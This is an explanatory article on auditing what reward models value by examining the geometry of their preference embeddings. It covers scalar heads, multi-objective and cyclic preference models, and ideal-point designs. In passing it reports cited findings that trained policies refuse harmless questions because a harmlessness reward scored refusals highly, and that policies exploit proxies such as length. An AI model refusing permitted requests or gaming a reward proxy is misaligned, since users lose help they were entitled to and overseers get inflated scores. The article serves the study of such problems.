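# Auditing what a reward model values by inspecting the geometry of its preference embeddings

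## Reward models, preference embeddings and what an audit asks

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers train it on comparisons of responses made by people or by other AI systems. They then use its scores to choose the best of several outputs, or to train a language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To compute the reward, the network first converts the text into a vector with a few thousand coordinates, called the preference embedding. In most designs, the reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates.

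An audit of this geometry examines the vectors, and the directions in which they differ, to find out which properties of a response raise its score. These might include accuracy and caution, but also length or a polite tone. The approach comes from interpretability research, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, and few people have applied it to reward models. In *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, Nadaf (2026) describes behavioural tests of reward models as a mature field and studies of their internals as almost non-existent.

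### From comparisons to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. A pair shows which response won and nothing about how good either was. To get from wins to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the form in current use by writing each strength as p = e^r and dividing through by e^(r_i), which leaves

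P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 between two scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)),

where x is the prompt and y a response. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss equals log 2, about 0.693, when the two scores tie, and approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. A reward of 3 means nothing until one knows what other responses to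 the same prompt received.

The network itself usually starts life as a language model. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each token, its hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. Developers replace the part that predicts the next token with a linear layer that outputs one number. The standard recipe keeps only the output at the final token and discards the rest, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The final token is a sensible place to read because its hidden state can draw on all the text before it. If φ(x, y) stands for that last hidden state, the reward is

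r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y) + b.

Here w is a vector of learned weights, called the reward direction, and b is a constant. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) follows this pattern, with a linear layer on top of a 72-billion-parameter model. Some reward models have no single w because their final stage is nonlinear or has several outputs.

Substituting the linear formula into the loss makes b cancel, and what remains is a single inner product:

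L = −log σ(w·(φ_chosen − φ_rejected)).

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this form to treat a preference as a direction in embedding space, which has 2,048 dimensions in one of their models and 4,096 in another. The quantity in brackets is the difference vector, written z below. Training turns w towards the difference vectors. It usually also adjusts the underlying language model, which reshapes the embeddings so that chosen and rejected responses separate along w. The procedure therefore partly resembles contrastive learning, in which a network learns a representation from pairs of examples. However, typical contrastive objectives arrange the whole space by similarity, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends on each difference vector only through its component along w.

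### One pair in two dimensions

Suppose someone asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The chosen answer includes an important caveat. The rejected answer is shorter and leaves the caveat out. Suppose also that the embedding has just two coordinates, one that rises with the caveat and one that rises with length. (Real coordinates seldom have such clean meanings.) Let

φ_chosen = (1.2, 0.9), φ_rejected = (0.2, 0.4), w = (0.8, 0.6), b = 0.3.

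The chosen answer scores 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.80, and the rejected one scores 0.70. The difference vector is z = (1.0, 0.5), and w·z = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10, which matches the gap between the scores. The caveat contributes 0.8 of that gap and length contributes 0.3. The probability that the chosen answer wins is σ(1.10), or 0.75, and the loss is 0.29.

Now take a second reward model with the same embeddings but weights w′ = (0.3, 1.6). Its margin is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.10, so it has the same probability and the same loss, mostly on account of length. The two models part ways on a pair in which the shorter answer is the one with the caveat:

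| Pair | Difference vector | Using w = (0.8, 0.6) | Using w′ = (0.3, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat in the longer answer | (1.0, 0.5) | margin 1.10, probability 0.75 | margin 1.10, probability 0.75 |
| Caveat in the shorter answer | (1.0, −0.5) | margin 0.50, probability 0.62 | margin −0.50, probability 0.38 |

Weights like w′ result from how training updates w. One step of gradient descent on a pair adds to w a small multiple of (1 − σ(w·z)) z, which for the first pair is 0.25 × (1.0, 0.5). The step raises the weights on both length and the caveat because the answers differed in both. If most chosen answers in a dataset share some trait, these additions accumulate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives high detail and a polite tone as examples of traits whose weight can grow even on prompts where they are irrelevant. Such a trait is a proxy, a measurable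 property that stands in for what people wanted but doesn't always match it.

Pairs also differ in how much they change w. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update to w is the prediction error, 1 − σ(w·z), multiplied by the length of the difference vector. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request lie far apart in embedding space. Two programs that differ by one logical mistake lie close together, so they change w much less even when the model is equally wrong about both pairs. On RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the smallest updates. Differences that are large in the embedding therefore tend to influence w more than small ones, regardless of how much they mattered to the people who made the comparisons.

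### What benchmark accuracy leaves open

The usual test of a reward model is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. On pairs like the first one in the table, this measure cannot distinguish w from w′, and real benchmarks contain many such pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict the winner in RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. In one subset, length and formatting dominated the features it found. In another, length still predicted the label although the designers had built the subset to be neutral. In a third, on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, so the problem varies across subsets.

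Average accuracy can also hide large differences between categories. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a sound answer and a flawed one. In the legal and compliance portion, the two answers had nearly equal word counts, so length could not explain the models' preferences. Across all categories, the models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. One model with an average of 74% got every pair right in a category where the flawed answer's reasoning was broken, but only 21% right where the flawed answer had dropped its hedges.

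Such a breakdown shows where a failure occurs but not why. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons directly, using language models that write a justification before they judge. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's reasons matched those of human experts far less often. In one case, where the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters, both models picked the same answer as the expert. o3 noted that the other answer broke the limit and omitted the product's name, while o3-mini cited emoji and a heading that promised short advertisements. A scalar reward model writes no justification, so an auditor can examine only its scores, weights and embeddings.

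### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

Most inspection methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space, so that projecting an embedding onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. To estimate a direction for hedging, for example, an auditor collects pairs of responses that differ only in whether they hedge, subtracts the embeddings in each pair, averages the differences and scales the result to length 1. Liu and colleagues obtain directions for particular flaws in much this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many concepts that fit the hypothesis, along with exceptions such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

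Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. For the reward direction w and a concept direction v, it is w·v / (‖w‖ ‖v‖), which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 1 for identical ones. A positive value means that moving an embedding along v raises the reward. In the medicine example, the length axis has a cosine of 0.60 with w and 0.98 with w′. It is harder to say how large a cosine must be to be meaningful, since even unrelated vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular.

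A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers fit to hidden states to test whether a property can be read from them. If a probe can predict from the embedding alone whether a response hedges, the embedding contains that information in an accessible form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend fitting the same probe to random labels as a control, because a flexible enough classifier can succeed on noise. A probe can also fail when the hidden states do contain the information, if its labels describe that information in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

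Directions and probes both require the auditor to name a property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + constant, with most of the f_i equal to zero.

The autoencoder's training balances the accuracy of this reconstruction against the number or size of the active terms. Each dictionary direction d_i, together with its activation f_i, is a sparse feature. People or language models then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. For a reward model, taking the inner product with w turns the sum into f_1 (w·d_1) + f_2 (w·d_2) + …, so w·d_i is the reward per unit of feature i. Nadaf builds this property into the library. However, the names are interpretations, and the dictionary is an approximation. Barez and colleagues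 report that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can recover substantially different features.

### Four questions that need separate answers

A claim such as "this reward model values length" can mean that the embedding encodes length, that the reward depends on it, that this dependence is spurious, or that a language model trained on the reward will exploit it. The next two sections cover which vector to inspect and how much of its geometry carries meaning. The sections after them cover these four meanings in order.

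Encoding is the weakest of these claims. If w were (1, 0) in the medicine example, length could still be read exactly from the second coordinate, but it would contribute nothing to the score. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between encoding and use in a trained network. Linear methods recovered category relations from all four language models studied, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, editing along the recovered directions often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

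An auditor has to intervene to show that the reward depends on a property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives the general advice to remove or change the information and see whether the later computation changes as expected. Null-space projection removes the information by subtracting a hidden state's component along the concept direction. Deleting the length coordinate in the example cuts the margin from 1.10 to 0.80 for w and to 0.30 for w′, revealing a difference that the first pair did not show. Activation patching changes the information by copying an internal activation from one input into the computation on another. A null result is less informative than a positive one because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

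A reward model isn't necessarily at fault for depending on a feature. It should respond to caveats in medical advice, for example, and an answer is sometimes longer because it contains one. A feature is spurious when it changes the reward without making the response better, and deciding whether it does requires a judgement about quality that embeddings don't provide. That judgement can be delicate, as an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows. A reward model correctly preferred the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776. Its preference flipped after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be misleading, and a reassuring sentence to the wrong one. They count both additions as changes that leave the substance alone. That is reasonable for a test of factual content, though a reader could fairly mark down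 an answer that carries such a warning.

Exploitation depends on the policy, the language model that developers train against the reward. An audit covers a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. Training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well, so its responses, called the policy-induced distribution, may look quite different from those in the audit. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with a harmlessness reward model on a public dataset of human comparisons. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, the policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model scored these refusals highly, while a second reward model that was not used in training penalised them. The problem did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and refusing was the right response, so an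 audit that used only such prompts could have missed it.

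## Which embedding is being inspected

Many reward models, like the one in the medicine example, have one vector for each response and one reward direction, w. Others have several reward directions, compare two responses by the angle between their vectors, or measure how far a response lies from a preferred point. An auditor has to know the scoring formula before interpreting a plot of embeddings, because a large angle between two responses means little in some designs but determines which response wins in others.

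### One reward direction

With a scalar head, the design described so far, only the component of a difference vector along w affects the reward. For instance, moving the chosen answer in the medicine example from (1.2, 0.9) by (3, −4) puts it 5 units away, more than four times the distance between the chosen and rejected answers. Its reward is still 1.80, including the constant b = 0.3, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Distances and angles between responses are therefore a poor guide to reward.

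The useful angle is between w and a concept direction. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two models that Nadaf examines, has a 4,096-dimensional embedding. Reward varies along one direction, and movement in the other 4,095 dimensions leaves it unchanged. Those dimensions can still hold plenty of information about the response.

### Nineteen directions and a gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named reward directions. They froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model that already had Bradley–Terry training and fitted a new linear layer to its last hidden states to predict ratings instead of comparisons. The ratings come from eight datasets in which people or language models had scored single responses, for example from 1 to 5.

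Five of the directions come from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five come from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness and gave an overall score. Another five concern code, one concerns safety, and three are general quality scores. Helpfulness appears twice because the two datasets used different raters and instructions, and the researchers kept the two directions separate.

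Each direction w_i gives a score s_i = w_i·φ(x, y). A second, smaller network, called the gate, reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights g_i(x) that sum to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) (s_i − λ_i s_verbosity).

Wang and colleagues included the subtraction because most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity. They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. They then trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

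For any one prompt the weights are constants, so the sum collapses into a scalar head with the direction

w(x) = Σ g_i(x) (w_i − λ_i w_verbosity).

For any single prompt, everything that holds for a scalar head also holds here, but the reward direction changes between prompts. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on helpfulness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, the first answer wins by 0.69 to 0.52. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the second wins by 0.76 to 0.27. The cosine between ArmoRM's reward direction and a concept is therefore undefined until the auditor fixes a prompt or chooses one of the 19 directions. Raw scores aren't comparable between designs either. Nadaf found typical gaps between chosen and rejected responses of 4 to 10 units in the Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

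ArmoRM uses the same frozen network as the original Bradley–Terry model, so both produce the same hidden states. On RewardBench, the original model scored 83.6 and ArmoRM scored 89.0. Accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat prompts rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. The hidden states therefore already encoded information that the original w did not use.

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM's accuracy on RewardBench, but high accuracy doesn't establish that the direction named "honesty" tracks honesty. The verbosity correction removes a direction's correlation with verbosity on one dataset, but this doesn't make the corrected direction perpendicular to the verbosity direction, and the correlation can return on different kinds of responses.

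Other researchers have nonetheless treated ArmoRM's outputs as separate rewards. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes language models trained on mixtures of ArmoRM's objectives and then scored on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. ArmoRM also produced those scores, so the experiment does not independently check what the directions measure.

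### Comparing responses by angle

Scalar heads, and ArmoRM for any given prompt, place all responses in a single order. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, drop this requirement. Their General Preference Model (GPM) converts the last hidden state into a short vector and compares two responses directly, using the coordinates two at a time. If one such block holds (a_i, b_i) for response i and (a_j, b_j) for response j, the score for i over j is

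s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j,

and the probability that i wins is σ(s). With several blocks, the model adds up their scores after multiplying each by a non-negative weight that can depend on the prompt. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of s, so the two probabilities always sum to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. Give every response the vector (r, c), where r is its reward and c is the same constant for all. Then

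s(i, j) = r_i c − c r_j = c (r_i − r_j),

which for c = 1 is the usual difference in rewards. In this case all the responses lie on a straight line, and position along the line is the reward.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues scale each vector to length 1. With a single block, the responses then lie on a circle and s(i, j) is the sine of the angle from i to j. Place three responses 120 degrees apart:

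A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866), C = (−0.5, −0.866).

- A against B: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- B against C: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866
- C against A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

Since σ(0.866) = 0.70, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. Scalar rewards cannot produce this cycle, because it would require r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A. These probabilities apply when s goes straight into the logistic function. Zhang and colleagues first divide s by 0.1, which raises each probability to 0.9998.

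Distance in this space is an unreliable measure of preference. The preference is strongest when two vectors are 90 degrees apart and vanishes when they coincide or point in opposite directions, so points as far apart as possible on the circle are tied. The direction around the circle that counts as winning is a convention, and published formulas differ on it. An auditor should determine the sign from a few pairs with known preferences before interpreting anything.

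To test GPM on cycles, the researchers built small datasets from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. GPM got every held-out comparison right in all four datasets, against 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. This shows that GPM can represent cycles, but not that people's preferences often contain them. One example in the paper compares three answers about the Mississippi Arts Center. A is more accurate than B, B discusses the right institution while C describes a different one, and C is more thorough than A. The researchers present this as a cycle under unchanged criteria, although the reason for the preference differs in each comparison.

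On RewardBench, GPM raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that different blocks can capture different aspects of quality, such as correctness or style, but their experiments measure only accuracy and the quality of trained policies, not what each block represents. In one comparison using 8-billion-parameter reward models, a policy trained with GPM wrote answers averaging 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model. The researchers attribute the extra length to GPM rewarding comprehensive answers, but a reward model that favored length itself would have the same effect.

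### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A single block cannot represent a response that beats every member of a three-response cycle. On the circle, a response beats only those within the next half-turn, but three responses that form a cycle must surround the centre, so no half-turn contains them all. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this and, more generally, that for any fixed number of blocks there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member. This is a problem for a reward model, since one answer may be plainly better than three flawed ones whose flaws are hard to rank.

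Their remedy is to compute two things from the same hidden state, a scalar reward r and a GPM vector v, and to add the results:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + (the GPM score of v_i against v_j).

The GPM score has an upper limit, so a large enough r can override any cycle. With a 2-billion-parameter base, the combined model averaged 57.6% on RewardBench 2, against 56.4% for GPM and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base, it reached 71.0%, against 70.1% for the other two. The gains are small, but the design appeals to an auditor because it seems to separate the overall ranking from the cycles.

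The separation is clean only if the vectors v average to zero. In the one trained model for which Huang and colleagues report the average, it was about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some ranking information. Under the formula, a response's GPM score averaged over all opponents is a fixed linear function of its own vector, and so is a second scalar reward. This second reward, which an auditor who inspected only r would miss, can reach about 0.53 in either direction with the reported average, before any scaling by the model.

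*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) points out that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive, since a strong ranking can outweigh it. A non-zero cyclic component therefore does not prove that the preferences contain a cycle.

### Training a policy on separate blocks

In May 2026, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, carried GPM's blocks through to the training of a language model. Their starting point was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that samples several responses to a prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO normally needs one score per response. The new method, GPRL, keeps a score for each block until a late stage:

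1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt, and a frozen GPM with three blocks embeds them.
2. Within each block, every response gets the average of its scores against the other seven.
3. GPRL subtracts the group's mean from these averages and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each block.
4. It adds the three results and uses the sum in place of the usual GRPO score.

Step 3 stops a block from dominating just because its numbers are larger. When the researchers normalised all blocks together instead, the average answer grew from 1,600 to 2,104 tokens and the win rate fell by about 4 points.

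A monitor also tracks each block's share of the total variance in scores. If the shares move too far from their starting values, GPRL lowers the weight of the block that has grown and holds the policy closer to its original behaviour. This assumes that when a policy exploits one proxy, one block will come to dominate the variance.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, GPRL had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a scalar Bradley–Terry reward. GPRL's win rate was 44.2% with one block, 51.9% with two, 56.5% with three and 55.7% with six. The monitor's effect grew during training, and after five passes through the data the win rate was 56.5% with it and 47.8% without it.

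These results are good evidence that the blocks contain different information and that keeping them apart helps, but weaker evidence about what each block means. In a footnote, Umer and colleagues describe the three blocks as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but they report no test of these labels. The monitor works without labels, which is useful in training but limits what it can tell an auditor. It can also miss a proxy that is spread evenly over the blocks, because the shares would stay the same while the policy exploited it.

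A change in the shares isn't always a fault. When the monitor's threshold was very sensitive, the win rate dropped to 52.4%, and the researchers think the monitor was suppressing legitimate improvement. They add that normalising each block will amplify any biases the GPM already has.

### Similarity to a goal

GPM changes how the vectors produce a score. Another approach keeps the scalar head and changes how training arranges the vectors. It began outside language, with Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent's representations so that a state and action lay close to the states that tended to follow, and far from randomly chosen states. They proved that under ideal training the inner product f of two such representations satisfies

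e^f = (probability of reaching the goal state later) / (how common that state is overall),

where the probability gives less weight to more distant times. Similarity between vectors thus becomes a forecast of where the agent is heading.

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, adapted this to text. They treat a partly written response as the state and the next token as the action. Their reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a multiple of a contrastive loss, which can be written as

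L_C = −log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) − log(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h_n))).

Here h_i and h_j are hidden states at an earlier and a later point in the chosen response. h_m is taken from a random point in the chosen response, and h_n from a random point in the rejected one. Training pulls h_i and h_j together and pushes h_m and h_n apart. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses only the final token, whereas this loss shapes the hidden states throughout a response.

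To use the result, the researchers average the final hidden states of all chosen responses in the training set and call this average the goal. The cosine between the goal and the hidden state at any token then estimates how promising the response is so far. An auditor could track this cosine through a response to see where it drops. But it measures resemblance to a typical chosen response, so any trait that chosen responses share, including length or a polite tone, becomes part of the goal. The link to probabilities is also looser than in the original theory, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, which limits e^f to between 0.37 and 2.72.

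In the main experiments, which were on mathematics, Nath and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks whose training problems the reward model had seen, and by 0.04 on average across five others. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, accuracy rose by 2.3%. The researchers also built goals from responses that human raters had scored highly on particular qualities, and used these goals to steer a Llama 3 model as it wrote. Helpfulness improved by 9.6% and complexity by 21.6% compared with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. This is better evidence of meaning than a label alone, because steering towards a goal changed the text in the intended way.

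GPM, from the same year, and its 2026 successors instead train on comparisons alone. They build the extra structure into the scoring formula, so their loss does not use similarity between hidden states.

### Distance from an ideal point

Under a scalar head, if some of a trait is good then more is always better. People's tastes are often not like that. In the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, each person has a favourite location a in the space of items and prefers whatever lies nearer to it. The reward is

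r(x, y) = −‖φ(x, y) − a‖².

Suppose one coordinate measures length and the ideal is 3. Responses at 1, 2.5 and 6 get rewards of −4, −0.25 and −9. Adding length raises the reward up to the ideal and lowers it beyond that, so whether the model rewards extra length depends on where the ideal lies and on which side of it the responses fall. The auditor has to check both.

Expanding the square shows how this relates to a scalar head:

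r = 2a·φ − ‖φ‖² − ‖a‖².

The last term is constant for a given person. If all embeddings have the same length, the middle term is also constant, and the model becomes a scalar head with direction 2a. Otherwise, reward rises fastest in the direction 2(a − φ), which differs between responses.

Plain Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, instead learn the ideal point a together with a matrix M, using (φ − a)ᵀM(φ − a) as the squared distance between a and an item's embedding φ. An auditor would like to have both the matrix, which describes which differences between items affect people's judgements, and the ideal point, which describes what people want.

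Learning M takes a lot of data because, with d coordinates, it has on the order of d² entries. *One for All* (2022) shows that if many people share one M and differ only in their ideal points, the number of comparisons needed from each person falls from the order of d² to the order of d. For an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, that would still mean thousands of comparisons per person. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) studies the case where people answer fewer than that.

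*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies the ideal point model to language and image generators. It passes a large model's embeddings through a small network f and measures squared distances in the new space. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The paper calls the framework interpretable, and an auditor can read a person's weights to see which prototypes that person is close to. But someone still has to examine the responses near a prototype to learn what it represents, because accurate predictions of people's choices do not show this.

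A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces distance with an inner product between vectors of equal length. For such vectors, the two measures rank responses identically. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a reimplementation that also uses an inner product, for simplicity. Unless the response vectors have equal lengths, this reimplementation is a scalar head for each user, and the "ideal point" is a direction that doesn't specify an ideal amount of any quality. The auditor therefore needs to check the code as well as the name of the method.

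The clearest case of interpretable dimensions is outside language models. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) inferred what visitors to a ceramics gallery were seeking from how they walked around it. They modelled the reward as minus half the squared distance to a learned point, in either ordinary or curved space. The coordinates were a visitor's distances to 13 exhibits plus two for position, so each had a meaning before training began. In the fitted curved-space model, being near two exhibits at once could affect the reward in a way that the separate distances did not explain. The data came from only 26 recorded visits. More importantly for reward models, the researchers chose the coordinates, whereas the coordinates of a language model's hidden state have no such labels.

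### Rewards without a linear head

Some rewards come from a generative judge, a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict. This judge has no w, but its verdict is a token, and the model scores every possible token by the inner product of its hidden state h with that token's vector. If u_1 and u_2 are the vectors for "1" and "2", the preference for the first response when the model chooses the verdict token is (u_1 − u_2)·h, up to a constant. An auditor can treat u_1 − u_2 as a reward direction and probe or patch h.

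The hidden state depends on the order of the two responses and on any reasoning the judge has already written. Zhang and colleagues note that models of this kind remain sensitive to order even after training on shuffled pairs. Running every comparison in both orders measures the effect. The judge's reasoning is easy to read, but to get good evidence that it caused the verdict, an auditor has to edit it and see whether the verdict changes.

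A rubric grader is a language model that marks a response against a list of criteria, and a fixed rule then combines the marks. An auditor can see the criteria and their weights but not what the grader responds to when it awards a mark, and the name of a criterion can mislead. In the Mississippi Arts Center example, answer B gave the wrong founding year and location but received a truthfulness rating of 5 out of 5 in UltraFeedback, while answer C, which described another museum, received 3. ArmoRM learned its truthfulness direction from ratings in that dataset. For each criterion, an auditor can still probe the grader's hidden states and test whether changes that should not matter alter the mark.

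Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Standard RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The policy π that does this best satisfies

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

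The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to that prompt. DPO puts the remaining expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts π directly. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward, which still ranks all responses in a single order.

This reward is a sum over tokens. If β is 0.1 and the policy gives a token a probability of 0.20 where the reference model gave 0.05, that token adds 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. An auditor can see which words raise the total and how much of it comes from the number of tokens. However, there is no single embedding to inspect, because each token has its own hidden state and its own output vector. The reward also depends on two networks, so any direction found in the policy has to be compared with its counterpart in the reference model.

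## What the training data fixes about the geometry and what it leaves arbitrary

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the embedding only through the scores it produces. Many arrangements of the responses in embedding space give the same scores and therefore the same loss. An auditor who measures angles or looks for clusters may therefore be measuring structure that arose by chance during training.

To see this for a scalar head, take any invertible matrix A. Replace every embedding φ by Aφ, and replace the reward direction w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new reward is

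(A⁻ᵀw)·(Aφ) = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = w·φ,

so every reward, predicted probability and loss stays the same. The angles usually do not. Let the embedding be φ = (quality, length) with w = (1, 0.5), and stretch the length coordinate tenfold:

| | Original coordinates | Length stretched tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Reward direction | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.05) |
| Cosine between the length axis and w | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Change in reward when a response grows by one unit of length | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

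By its cosine, length looks important in one column and negligible in the other, although the two models are the same function.

The stretch also changes which responses are closest to each other. Before it, a response at (0, 0) is closer to one at (0, 0.5) than to one at (1, 0). The stretch moves the response at (0, 0.5) to (0, 5), so the one at (1, 0) is now closer. If quality and length originally vary by equal amounts, length now varies ten times as much and becomes the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation.

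The transformation preserves the quantity in the last row of the table because that quantity describes a real change in a response. If an edit moves the embedding by δ, it moves the transformed embedding by Aδ, and (A⁻ᵀw)·(Aδ) = w·δ. The transformation therefore also preserves the sign of the cosine between w and δ, but a suitable A can turn any positive cosine into any other value between 0 and 1.

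Even the sign of the cosine can change when the concept direction is a probe's weight vector. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that probe weights transform as w does, while displacements transform as φ does. Suppose a probe for padding has weights (−0.4, 1), because padded answers are long and slightly worse. Its cosine with w is 0.08. In the stretched coordinates, the probe that gives the same readings has weights (−0.4, 0.1), and its cosine with the new reward direction is −0.96. Researchers often compare probe weights with displacements by cosine, since both are stored as lists of the same length. It is safer to correlate the probe's readings with the rewards over a set of responses, because A changes neither.

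Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged. With the reward added, part of their list looks like this:

| Measurement | Transformations that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|
| Reward, effect of an edit on the reward, number of dimensions the embeddings span | Any invertible linear map |
| Cosines between displacements, leading principal components, nearest neighbours | Rotations, reflections and equal stretching in all directions |
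| Distances, lengths, reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder | Rotations and reflections only |

### The same freedom in other designs

In one block of the General Preference Model, the score a_i b_j − b_i a_j is the signed area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. Any linear map that preserves area and orientation leaves the score unchanged. For example, doubling the first coordinate and halving the second moves two responses from the earlier cycle, (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.866), to (2, 0) and (−1, 0.433). The score is still 0.866, but the angle between the vectors grows from 120 to 157 degrees.

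Scaling every vector to length 1, as Zhang and colleagues do, rules out such a stretch. If there is only one block and three responses lie along different lines through the centre, only rotations remain. If there are several blocks and two have equal weights, some rotations also mix their coordinates without changing any score or any vector's total length, so the division into blocks is partly arbitrary. The prompt-dependent gate prevents this mixing when it gives the blocks unequal weights, so its output is worth checking before anyone names the blocks.

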